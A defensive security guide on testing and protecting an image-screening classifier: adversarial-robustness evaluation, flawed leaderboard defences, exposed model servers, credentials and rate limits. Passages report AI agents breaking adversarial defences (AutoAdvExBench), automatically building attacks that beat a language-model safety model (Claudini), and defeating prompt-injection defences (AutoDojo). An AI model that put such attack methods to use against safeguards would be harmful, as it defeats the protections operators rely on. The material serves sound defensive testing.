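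Passing every check does not prove that a classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, while some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. Smooth progress during the attack is also weak evidence of robustness. Durgule found that adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly stable gradient directions.

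### Three leaderboard scores that fell

RobustBench lists AutoAttack's result beside the lowest robust accuracy from any known evaluation. Three CIFAR-10 entries illustrate the checks. The table also gives the same classifier's score without the added component, if the leaderboard lists that score.

| Added component | AutoAttack | Best known | Without the component | What the stronger evaluation did |
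|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | Ran both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Neural-ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | Added images built by Auto-PGD on the classifier without the block |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Not listed | Ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy once and Square Attack 30 times |

MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training, replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself. This removes the effect of small changes to the image, along with much of the gradient. BPDA restores a usable gradient by ignoring the replacement on the backward pass. MeanSparse initially appeared to raise robust accuracy by 1.57 percentage points, but the revised accuracy is 0.61 points below the unmodified classifier's. Another MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08 to 68.94 percent, also below its original classifier's 71.07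 percent.

A neural-ODE block computes its output by following a differential equation through many small steps. Over such a long computation, gradients can shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. The transfer attack builds the image without using the block, so it doesn't need those gradients. Under this attack, an apparent gain of 4.72 points became a loss of 2.36. The evaluations of the modified and unmodified classifiers differed, so these comparisons don't prove that the additions do harm, but they give no reason to think the additions help.

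In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide for an attack. This is model C in the earlier table of AutoAttack's parts, where Square Attack had already done better than every gradient-based attack. That result was a reason to search longer, and 30 runs of Square Attack found many more errors. Pintor and colleagues attacked another network of this type by averaging the gradient over random points near each image and using more steps, which cut robust accuracy from 67 to 9 percent.

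RobustBench automatically flags entries on which Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks. It flags the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all entries but not the MeanSparse entries, so a tester can't rely on this check alone.

### Purification and repeated submissions

Diffusion-based purification is a defence that adds random noise to each image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classification. This is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced a version called DiffPure, checked for gradient masking and concluded that it was not a problem because Square Attack succeeded less often than AutoAttack.

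*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) overturned that conclusion by computing exact gradients through the whole process and averaging them over the randomness. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.64 to 55.96 percent, and a related defence, GDMP, fell from 90.10 to 40.97 percent. The earlier check was misleading because randomness also hinders black-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues had already written in 2019 that randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail.

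In *DiffBreak* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found further errors in the attack code from earlier studies. Rounding probably caused some programs to run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps on the forward and backward passes. Other programs averaged over too few random runs or left out some of the routes by which the input affects the output. With correct gradients and several purifications of each image, robust accuracy fell below 17.19 percent. The researchers also argue that, besides getting past the purifier, a gradient attack exploits weaknesses in the diffusion model, which is itself a trained network, and steers it towards producing images that the classifier gets wrong.

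Testing each image only once also makes a random defence look more robust than it is, because an attacker can resubmit the same input, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer*. If each altered photo gets through 20 percent of the time, a single trial per photo would give a robust accuracy of about 80 percent, but a forum member who uploads the same photo ten times has an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Ten uploads take one day at the forum's limit and require no search.

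The service could purify each upload 11 times and take a majority vote. If each purified copy has an independent 20 percent chance of fooling the classifier, the vote is wrong only 1.2 percent of the time, and the member has an 11 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten uploads. But if a better attack raises the chance for each copy to 60 percent, the vote is wrong 75 percent of the time. Kassis and colleagues found that voting helped against ordinary attacks, but their own attack, which makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, still brought robust accuracy close to zero.

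Newer purifiers still produce encouraging results. On pictures of web-shop pages, Lin and colleagues report 85.0 percent accuracy under attack with one purifier. Simple transformations that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did reached at most 40.0 percent. The attackers in that test knew the model but not the purifier. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to attackers who don't know the defence a bare minimum, and say it in no way suggests that the defence will withstand later attacks.

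### Adaptive attacks and why they resist automation

An adaptive attack is designed against the defence under test. The tester works out why existing attacks fail and changes the attack to address the reason. For example, if the screening company added a detector for suspicious photos, the attack would have to lower the banned scores and the detector's score at the same time. An attack on the classifier alone might produce images that the detector catches easily, which would make the detector look far better than it is.

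Some of this work is easy to automate, such as detecting a zero gradient, running more steps or keeping the best image. Choosing a loss that covers every part of a defence is harder, and Pintor and colleagues found no general way to automate it. Auto-PGD solved only some of their cases. Against the defence with a "reject" category, it reduced robust accuracy to 2 percent with cross-entropy but only to 20 percent with the DLR loss. The defence tended to give all the categories nearly equal scores, which made the denominator in DLR tiny, and the loss stopped being useful.

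Much of the work also comes before the attack. Carlini and colleagues report that the researchers who broke the 2018 conference defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. It includes 24 defences rewritten as clear teaching exercises and 51 implementations from real research code. For each one, an agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to alter the images within that budget. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

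The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* gives these results:

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

An earlier version shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real implementations to accept an image and return scores in the required form, and made 22 of them differentiable. It then ran a working one-step attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. It never worked out how to fix misleading gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. The failures therefore reflect old and untidy code as well as the difficulty of designing attacks.

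These figures almost certainly understate what agents can do now. The newest model in the benchmark's page of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and agents have since made progress on related tasks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly modified and tested white-box attacks on language models, and their best methods beat more than 30 existing ones. According to the paper's conference abstract, the best method had a success rate of up to 80 percent against one safety model, compared with under 50 percent for existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on, and they rarely produced genuinely new ideas.

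Automated attacks on other defences have had mixed results. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an AI agent. Five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the automated attack succeeded against four of them. *APEX* (2026) tried the same tool with another model, but the tool hardly improved on the original attacks, so the paper left that setting out of its stress tests. The screening company should have a current agent attack its defence, since that costs little compared with a specialist's time, but if the agent fails, someone still has to find out why.

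### After a real failure

Once the checks show that the classifier is vulnerable, the company should find out which part of the service failed before changing anything. Retraining won't help much if the cause is a badly chosen threshold or a resizing step that discards most of the photo.

The company should keep every successful adversarial example in a regression set, a fixed collection of inputs that it runs again after each change. Passing this set shows only that the old images no longer fool the classifier. Suppose 60 of 200 altered photos got through the original service, and 57 of those 60 fail after retraining. Reporting a robust accuracy of 98.5 percent would be wrong, because a fresh attack on the new model might get 45 photos through. Robust accuracy would then be 77.5 percent, which is better than the original 70 percent but below the 85 percent pass mark.

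The old images also provide a transfer check. If one of the three that still fool the classifier was made from a photo on which the fresh attack fails, the fresh attack has missed a known error. It also helps to run the attack once with the fix switched off, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for defences in general. The attack should succeed again, and if it doesn't, something other than the fix is blocking it.

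Training only on the saved images is a poor fix, because the classifier can learn those patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones. Adversarial training avoids this by continually generating new examples, but it can still mask gradients. Talluri cites research that found, under some settings, masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. The retest should therefore include attacks not used in training, with new random starts and banned photos kept out of the training data. It should also measure again how many harmless photos the service hides, since the fix may have made the classifier stricter overall.

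## Restricting network access to the endpoint

In the tests so far, we assumed that forum members can send only ten photos a day and never see a score. Neither limit holds if the company leaves the model server's port open to the internet with no login or rate limit. Anyone who finds the port can then query the model directly and read every score, and at 50 requests per second, Square Attack's 5,000 queries take 100 seconds instead of 500 days.

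Network controls keep callers on the intended route, but they don't make the classifier harder to fool for callers they let in. For example, a forum member's altered photo passes through the firewalls like any other photo.

### From the internet to the model server

A public address lets any machine on the internet try to connect. The screening company's API gateway needs one because customers connect from outside the company's network, but the model server and the staging copy don't. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to its hosted Kubernetes service, recommends machines without public addresses and a managed filter in front of any endpoint that must be reachable from the internet. Leaving a machine without a public address stops outsiders from connecting to it directly, but doesn't stop someone who has already taken over another machine on the company's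 network.

A large customer may be able to avoid the public address too. Cloud providers sell private links, which connect a customer's private network to one service without crossing the public internet. But a link usually serves a whole network, so someone who breaks into the forum's web server can also use it.

For other customers, a firewall can accept connections only from an allow-list of known addresses. A stolen credential is then useless from anywhere else. Allow-lists work poorly when a customer's address changes often or is shared with unrelated users of the same hosting company.

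A firewall rule can also fail to apply. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Docker, a common program for running software in containers, routes traffic around the Linux firewall tool ufw, so an administrator can block a port in ufw and still leave it open to the internet. The administrator can fix this by publishing the port only on the machine's own internal address, 127.0.0.1, and can test the fix by trying to connect from a different network. A timeout is a good sign, but the server may still answer over IPv6, on another port or through a forgotten tunnel.

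TLS encrypts the connection and lets the forum use a certificate to check that it has reached the real gateway. An eavesdropper can't read or change the photos, credentials or scores in transit. Ordinary TLS doesn't identify the caller, so the gateway needs a credential or a client certificate for that. Many services decrypt the traffic at the load balancer and send it on unencrypted, so someone inside the network could read it.

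The API gateway then compares each request with a list of permitted paths. The screening service needs only the prediction path, so the gateway should refuse all others, including those for the KServe interfaces that list models or explain predictions. The gateway cannot block requests that reach the endpoint without passing through it.

Segmentation divides the internal network into zones so that the model server accepts connections only from the gateway. An attacker who breaks into the company's billing system then has no direct access to the classifier, but one who breaks into the gateway still does. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists firewalls, gateways and segmentation together as one control.

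The last control covers connections that the model server opens. Once a classifier has loaded its parameters, it has little need to contact the internet. Akamai describes an attack on Ollama, a program for running language models, in which a script tried three tools in turn to download a malicious program. A single rule against outgoing connections would have blocked all three. Such a rule can't stop code that arrives inside the request, and an attacker can still send data to any destination that the rule permits, such as a storage service. An attacker can also send data out through domain name lookups by hiding it in the names.

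### What December 2026 changes for TLS

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so an administrator can't tell which TLS settings the findings affect. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

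Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had urged the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up the same move, warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported for The Record that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery is valid but kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. The centre estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of UK internet traffic.

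For the screening company, recorded traffic mainly puts the photos at risk, because the company can replace a credential next year but can't make an exposed photo private again. It should list every place where it uses TLS and turn on hybrid key exchange at the gateway. Hybrid exchange combines a current method with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper has to break both. OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, has supported it since version 3.5 in 2025. Hybrid exchange is also a sensible hedge because, according to Martin, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards that same week, separate from the new discovery. The forum's software has to support the hybrid method too, or the connection falls back to the old one.

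### Why some interfaces amount to running code

Serving software usually has more than one interface. The prediction interface takes a photo and returns scores. A management interface loads, replaces and removes models, and a metrics interface reports data such as request counts, errors and processor load.

Someone who can load a model can often run code. TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, runs a Python file from the model package to prepare the input and format the output. Triton, NVIDIA's model server, can run models written as Python programs. Some file formats for stored parameters can contain instructions that Python executes when it opens the file, which is also how the flaw in ART's Kubeflow component works. Ray, a system for spreading Python work over many machines, runs commands that callers submit as jobs.

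An attacker with this access could replace the classifier with one that lets every photo through, and would then not need adversarial examples. They could also copy the original's parameters and run white-box attacks on their own hardware.

Metrics can reveal model names and versions. If the service publishes a running count of hidden photos, someone who uploads a photo at a quiet time could tell from the count whether it was hidden. The metrics software can also have flaws. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, describes one in NVIDIA's exporter of GPU metrics (CVE-2026-47483), which was exposed to the internet on hundreds of servers. Crashing the exporter doesn't stop predictions, but operators lose the GPU metrics they use to spot problems.

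### What common serving software exposes

The table gives default settings as of late 2025, except for Ollama's, which date from November 2026. Defaults change between releases, and container images often override them, so an administrator should check the installed copy. On Linux, `ss -ltnp` lists the addresses and ports on which programs are listening.

| Software | Other machines can connect by default | Login by default | Where the sensitive interfaces are |
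|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe | No, but some container set-ups allow it | Token, in versions since 2024 | Management on port 8081, metrics on 8082 |
| Triton | Yes | None | Model control and shared memory on the prediction ports, 8000 and 8001; metrics on 8002 |
| KServe | Depends on the cluster's gateway | None of its own | Depends on the model server that it runs |
| vLLM | Yes | None; an optional key covers only paths that begin with /v1 | Metrics and some control functions on the prediction port, 8000 |
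| Ray | Not the dashboard, but many cluster set-ups open it | None; optional token since late 2025 | Job submission on the dashboard port, 8265 |
| Ollama | No | None | Loading and creating models on the prediction port, 11434 |

A firewall can separate TorchServe's interfaces by port number. Triton, vLLM and Ollama may receive requests to load a model or change a setting on the same port as prediction requests, so the gateway has to filter by path.

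Containers explain many of the exceptions in the table. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so a server that listens only there is unreachable even from the host machine. Developers therefore make it listen on every address and rely on something outside the container to restrict access.

### Three failures in serving software

In October 2023 the security company Oligo disclosed that TorchServe's management interface could be open to other machines without a login, although the documentation described it as local. By default, TorchServe would also fetch a model from any web address that a caller supplied (CVE-2023-43654). Together, these flaws let a stranger load a package and run its code. Oligo found tens of thousands of exposed addresses. Version 0.8.2 added a warning about the setting for permitted web addresses, and later versions required a token and turned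 off model loading after start-up. The maintainers archived the project in August 2025, so new flaws are unlikely to get official fixes, and a company that still runs TorchServe should plan a replacement.

In August 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz published a chain of three flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) in the Triton component that runs Python models. An oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a private block of memory. Triton lets callers register shared memory by name, and it accepted the name of this private block. The attacker could then read and write the block, and from there take control of the server without logging in or loading a model. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07. A gateway that forwarded only prediction requests should have stopped the attack at the registration step, even on an unpatched server.

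Ray is a harder case because Anyscale, the company behind it, did not consider the missing login a flaw. It disputed CVE-2023-48022 on the grounds that Ray is meant to run only inside a trusted network. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed clusters since September 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign and reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though this does not mean they were all compromised. Anyscale's design is defensible, but it leaves network controls as the only protection, and many users evidently had none.

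### Open Ollama servers

A company may use a language model served by Ollama as a classifier, for instance to screen comments. Ollama listens only on 127.0.0.1 after installation, so other machines can reach it only if someone exposes it, often by publishing its port from a container.

Published counts of exposed Ollama hosts differ widely. SentinelOne and Censys, which scan the internet for security purposes, found 175,000 reachable hosts in 130 countries, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a far lower total for February 2026, and a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 covered 7,675. These figures do not show a decline, because the largest is a total over 293 days, during which hosts came and went. About 23,000 of those hosts accounted for most of the activity.

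LeakIX argues that these servers are cloud deployments rather than hobby machines at home. The four largest networks on its list, led by Amazon's, account for about a third of the servers, so the claim is probably right for many of them but hasn't been shown for all. Some of the servers held privately fine-tuned models. Ollama can upload a model to another server on request, so an attacker could copy a model's parameters as well as use the model.

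Rapid7's scan is the most informative because it looked for signs that strangers had already been there. Cornelißen reports such signs on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8 percent, all of them found in the lists of installed models:

- On 3,091 servers there were marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of them with the server's own address in the name.
- On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. The operator of that address then knows that the server obeys strangers and can open outgoing connections.
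- On 55, model names contained encoded file paths, including the path to the system's password file. This shows what the attackers wanted, not that they got it.

A model list can mislead because the owner may have created an odd entry and an intruder can delete one. Rapid7 advises treating a server with an unexplained entry as compromised, which means rebuilding it and replacing its credentials rather than just deleting the model.

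Most intruders seem to want free computing. Sysdig describes an attacker who pointed an automated hacking tool at an open Ollama server without exploiting a software flaw. The server had no usage quota and was free to use. The same conditions would suit someone running a black-box attack, who needs many responses from the model and would prefer that no one track the number.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that looked like misconfigured Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers (LiteLLM is a gateway for language models). The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, or about 1,100 requests per decoy per day. Roughly three quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models or versions were running, and only about 6 percent of the addresses sent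 requests for generated text. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection and designed the decoys to look inviting, but the results still suggest that opening a port for even one afternoon is risky.

Wider surveys are harder to interpret. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63 percent in nine months. Over 40 percent of them ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, so this is not a count of model servers, and Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a weakness. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a VPN company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Of these, 2 percent had an HTTP login, though some of the others may check credentials at a later step.

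### A worked example in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs software in pods, each consisting of one or more containers that share a network address. Unless someone restricts them, all pods in a cluster can connect to one another. Google Cloud recommends denying traffic between pods and to the internet by default, then allowing only what each application needs.

In this example, Triton runs the screening classifier in a namespace (a named group of resources) called `models`, and the API gateway runs in another called `edge`. The first policy blocks all traffic into and out of every pod in `models`. The second allows only traffic from the gateway to port 8000.

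```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all
  namespace: models
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway-to-classifier
  namespace: models
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: classifier
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
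        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: edge
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

As written, a caller must be in `edge` and carry the label `gateway`. A hyphen in front of `podSelector` would split these conditions into two separate rules, one admitting every pod in `edge` and the other admitting pods labelled `gateway` in `models`.

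The classifier can still reply to the gateway, because Kubernetes permits replies on a connection it has allowed. The classifier can't download its parameters at start-up, so the company should build them into the container image, which the host machine fetches outside the pod's network. If `edge` also blocks outgoing traffic, it needs a rule that allows the gateway to connect to the classifier.

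Kubernetes accepts these policies without an error even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce them, so the company has to test them. The script below starts a temporary pod for each attempt and prints the HTTP status code, or 000 if there was no answer.

```bash
IP=$(kubectl -n models get pod -l app=classifier \
     -o jsonpath='{.items[0].status.podIP}')

try() {   # namespace, label, address
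  kubectl -n "$1" run "probe-$RANDOM" --rm -i --quiet \
    --restart=Never --labels="app=$2" --image=curlimages/curl \
    --command -- curl -s -m 5 -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' "$3"
}

try edge    gateway "http://$IP:8000/v2/health/ready"
try edge    other   "http://$IP:8000/v2/health/ready"
try default gateway "http://$IP:8000/v2/health/ready"
try edge    gateway "http://$IP:8002/metrics"
try models  other   "https://1.1.1.1"
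```

The tester should run it once before applying the policies and once after.

| Attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway to the prediction port | 200 | 200 |
| Another pod in `edge` to the prediction port | 200 | 000 |
| A pod labelled `gateway` in the wrong namespace | 200 | 000 |
| Gateway to the metrics port | 200 | 000 |
| A pod in `models` to the internet | Any code but 000 | 000 |

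The first run is necessary because a connection can fail for other reasons, such as a mistyped port, and the policy would then appear to work. The script uses numerical addresses because the policies also block name lookups, so a request to a named website would fail even if the route to the internet were open. The script belongs on the staging copy, since a temporary pod with the gateway's label might receive real customers' traffic.

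Triton's model-control and shared-memory interfaces use the same port as predictions, 8000, so the gateway can still reach them under these policies. The last test is therefore a POST request to `/v2/repository/index`, which lists the available models, sent from outside the cluster with a valid customer credential. The gateway should refuse the request, and Triton's log should not show it.

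## Authenticating callers and limiting what each may do

A firewall can limit which machines reach the gateway, but an intruder on the forum's web server connects from an approved address. The gateway therefore has to check who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may do what the request asks (authorisation). Query limits also depend on authentication, because the gateway can't count a caller's requests if it can't tell callers apart.

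### Four kinds of credential

Many services start with an API key, a long random string that the customer's program sends with every request. With OAuth 2.0, the program sends a client ID and a secret to a login server, which returns an access token that typically works for minutes or an hour. With mutual TLS, the customer's machine proves when it connects that it holds the private key for a certificate. Workload identity suits programs in the company's own cloud, where the platform identifies the running program and gives it a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a secret in its settings.

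| Credential | What it proves | How a thief gets it | How to replace it | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The caller has a copy of the key | From code, settings files, infected computers or a supplier that stores it | Issue a second key, switch over, delete the first | Delete it at the gateway |
| OAuth access token | The login server recently granted these permissions | From logs, memory or browser storage, or by using a stolen client secret to request new tokens | The program fetches a new one; the client secret needs its own replacement | Disable the client, then wait for expiry or keep a list of cancelled tokens |
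| Mutual TLS certificate | The caller holds the matching private key | By copying the key file or taking over the machine | Issue a new certificate before the old one expires | Revoke it, and set the gateway to check for revoked certificates |
| Workload identity | The platform recognises the program | By taking over the program or starting another under the same identity | The platform does this automatically | Remove the identity's permissions |

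An API key's main weakness is that it usually works until someone deletes it. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines data that malware had copied from 5,871 computers, released free on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained 24 keys for AI services that still worked. Most of the access tokens in one common format had lasted an hour or less, but malware can also take the longer-lived refresh tokens that programs use to get new ones. Short-lived access tokens therefore help only if the thief does not also get the secret used to renew them.

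OAuth still has an advantage here, because the forum sends its client secret only to the login server. An API key travels with every photo and can end up in the logs of any machine that handles the request. Mutual TLS exposes even less, since the private key never leaves the forum's machine. The login server can also tie a token to the forum's certificate, so a copied token is useless without the private key.

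For a large customer such as the forum, tokens tied to a certificate are probably worth the effort. A small customer may be unable to manage certificates, in which case a key that works only from listed addresses is a reasonable second choice. For services inside the company, Google Cloud recommends workload identity for every production cluster.

### What stolen keys have cost

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lost credits worth about $600,000 when an attacker stole an API key (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A software fault silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, then used the key for three weeks.

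METR's own tests use so much computing power that heavy use and strange errors looked normal. Not all users could see rate-limited requests on its dashboard. The credits were free, so no budget ran out, and keys of this type had no spending limit. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, made its credentials expire sooner and introduced a security review for tools that researchers put online.

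Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes cases in which resellers of cheap AI access used exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges. Keys can also leak from a supplier. In May 2026 Braintrust, whose software evaluates AI applications, told customers to replace the keys they had stored with it after hackers entered one of its cloud accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

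The thieves in the METR and Unit 42 accounts wanted language models, and neither account mentions adversarial examples. But stolen access would suit an attack on a classifier just as well. At one request per second, three weeks of access would allow 1.8 million queries, enough to run Square Attack to its limit of 5,000 queries per photo on 362 photos. A thief may need less time than that. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

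### One token through the gateway

Suppose the forum's server sends a photo with the token below, a JSON Web Token (JWT) shown decoded, without its header or signature. Its times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and make it valid for ten minutes from noon UTC on 5 December 2026.

```json
{
  "iss": "login.screening.example",
  "sub": "forum-17",
  "aud": "screening-live",
  "iat": 1796472000,
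  "exp": 1796472600,
  "scope": "predict"
}
```

1. **Signature.** The login server signed the token with its private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes "predict" to "deploy", the check fails. The gateway should accept only signing methods that the company has chosen, because some older software let the token's header choose, and "none" was one of the choices.
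2. **Issuer.** The `iss` field must name the company's own login server, and the public key in the first step must belong to that server.
3. **Audience.** The `aud` field must name the live screening service. A token for the billing system has a genuine signature from the same issuer, but the gateway refuses it. The staging copy needs its own audience, or its tokens would also work on the live service.
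4. **Expiry.** At 12:15 the gateway refuses this token. Many gateways allow a minute or so for clocks that disagree.
5. **Scope.** A prediction needs the scope `predict`, which this token has. A request to load a model needs `deploy`, so it fails even though the caller really is the forum.
6. **Decision.** The gateway looks up forum-17 and checks that the account is active and within its limits. It then forwards the photo with the account number in a header, after deleting any such header that the caller supplied.

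A failure in the first four steps normally returns status 401, and a missing scope returns 403. The company should test these refusals after every change to the gateway by sending one request with no token, one with an expired token, one with the wrong audience and one with the wrong scope. The METR server would have failed the first of these tests. The gateway should also refuse requests when it can't obtain the keys it needs.

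Signing a token doesn't encrypt it, so anyone who gets a copy can read it. Okta found names, phone numbers or email addresses in 17.7 percent of the 44,791 JWTs in its sample, which is a good reason to identify the forum by account number.

The model server can check tokens as well. In Red Hat's design for serving models within a company, the gateway requires a token from every caller, but the check at the model endpoint is optional. If it is on, an intruder who gets past the gateway still needs a token.

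### Who may do what

The gateway authenticates a caller by establishing its name, such as forum-17. It then authorises the request by checking it against that name's permissions. Companies usually attach permissions to roles so that they don't have to set them for each person.

| Permission | Customer | Tester | Operator | Access administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request predictions from the live service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
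| See full scores on the staging copy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deploy a model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Create credentials, assign roles, raise limits | No | No | No | Yes |

Nobody should hold the first three permissions together. Someone with all three could deploy a classifier that ignores any photo with a certain pattern in the corner, confirm from the scores that the pattern works, and then get banned photos through the live service. The login server should therefore refuse to make one person both a tester and an operator. The rule has to apply to people rather than accounts, or an employee with two accounts could hold both roles.

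Under the permissions in the table, operators cannot check that a new model responds to requests. An automatic check can do this for them, with its own workload identity and permission only to request predictions.

The fourth role exists because attackers with stolen developer accounts create new keys, remove billing limits and disable alerts and logging, according to Unit 42. An administrator could also assign themselves the other roles, so a second person should approve every role change.

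If customers can fetch earlier results by number, the service has to check that each result belongs to the customer who asks for it, because roles don't determine whose data a caller may see. RAND also recommends a separate token for each application, with only the privileges that application needs. If the forum's website and mobile app have separate credentials, the company can cancel the credentials for one without interrupting the other.

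### What the response gives away

The role table covers what callers may ask for, but the company also has to decide how much information each response contains. Suppose the screening service checks eight banned categories. The second column below gives the most information one response could carry, assuming 32-bit scores. The useful amount is smaller because the scores are related.

| Response | Upper limit | What the attacker loses | What an honest customer loses |
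|---|---|---|---|
| Eight full scores | 256 bits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Eight scores in whole percentages | 53 bits | Sight of very small changes | Very little |
| Categories above a fixed threshold | 8 bits | Score-based attacks | The ability to sort photos by score |
| "Hide" or "show" | 1 bit | Also the reason for a refusal | The reason for a decision |

Rounding, the weakest of these restrictions, slows score-based attacks but doesn't prevent them. It hides small changes in the score, such as the earlier fall from 97.30 to 97.21, which defeats gradient estimates that rely on tiny steps. Square Attack makes larger changes, so more of them will probably still show in the rounded score. An attacker can also find an image on the edge between 97 and 96 and use that edge the way a label-only attack uses the edge between two labels.

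Returning only labels hides the scores if the caller can't choose the threshold. If the forum can set a threshold with each request, as Rekognition's customers can, it can find a score to within one percentage point in seven requests. The first tests whether the score is above 50, the second whether it is above 25 or 75, and so on. The company should fix the threshold for each account and let only administrators change it.

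Even then, hiding scores gives limited protection. The best label-only attack in the earlier tests fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on two thirds of photos within 100 queries. Transfer attacks don't need scores either. An attacker can train the substitute model on the service's labels, although each label contains less information than a set of scores. Forum members never saw scores, so hiding them protects only against the forum itself or someone with its credentials.

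This protection makes the classifier less useful to honest customers. Suppose the forum flags 3,000 photos a month, of which 1,000 score below 70 and may be mistakes. Moderators who see the scores can check just those 1,000, but with labels alone they have to check all 3,000 or trust the classifier. The company could instead return "banned", "borderline" or "permitted", which would keep the review queue short and give an attacker only one more boundary to search. It could also send exact scores in a daily file. An attacker would then have to wait a day for the scores from one round of images before using them to design the next, though each round could contain many images.

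Before choosing a response format, the company should run Square Attack against the staging copy with each one and compare the median number of queries the attack needs. If rounding raises the median only from 100 to 150, it provides little defence.

Another option is to give suspicious callers slightly wrong answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend this in a joint advisory on companies that train their own language models on a rival's answers. It is risky for a screening service, because a legitimate caller wrongly flagged as suspicious could end up publishing a banned photo or hiding a harmless one. Adding small errors to the scores while keeping the labels correct would do less harm, but an attacker can average out random errors by sending the same photo repeatedly.

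### How many accounts one attacker can hold

A per-account limit does little if one person can open a thousand accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average was under 700 exchanges per account, fewer than many ordinary customers would make, although one of the companies sent 3.4 million through only hundreds of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. That many forum accounts, each allowed ten uploads a day, could send 200,000 queries a day. Few people would open that many accounts to post a banned photo, but even 100 would allow 1,000 queries a day.

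One person can easily open many accounts if a service requires only an email address. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes free AI services that accept disposable addresses. One of them, Groq, allows 30 requests a minute and, on some models, 1,000 a day. If a screening service had the same limits, five accounts could send Square Attack's 5,000 queries in a day.

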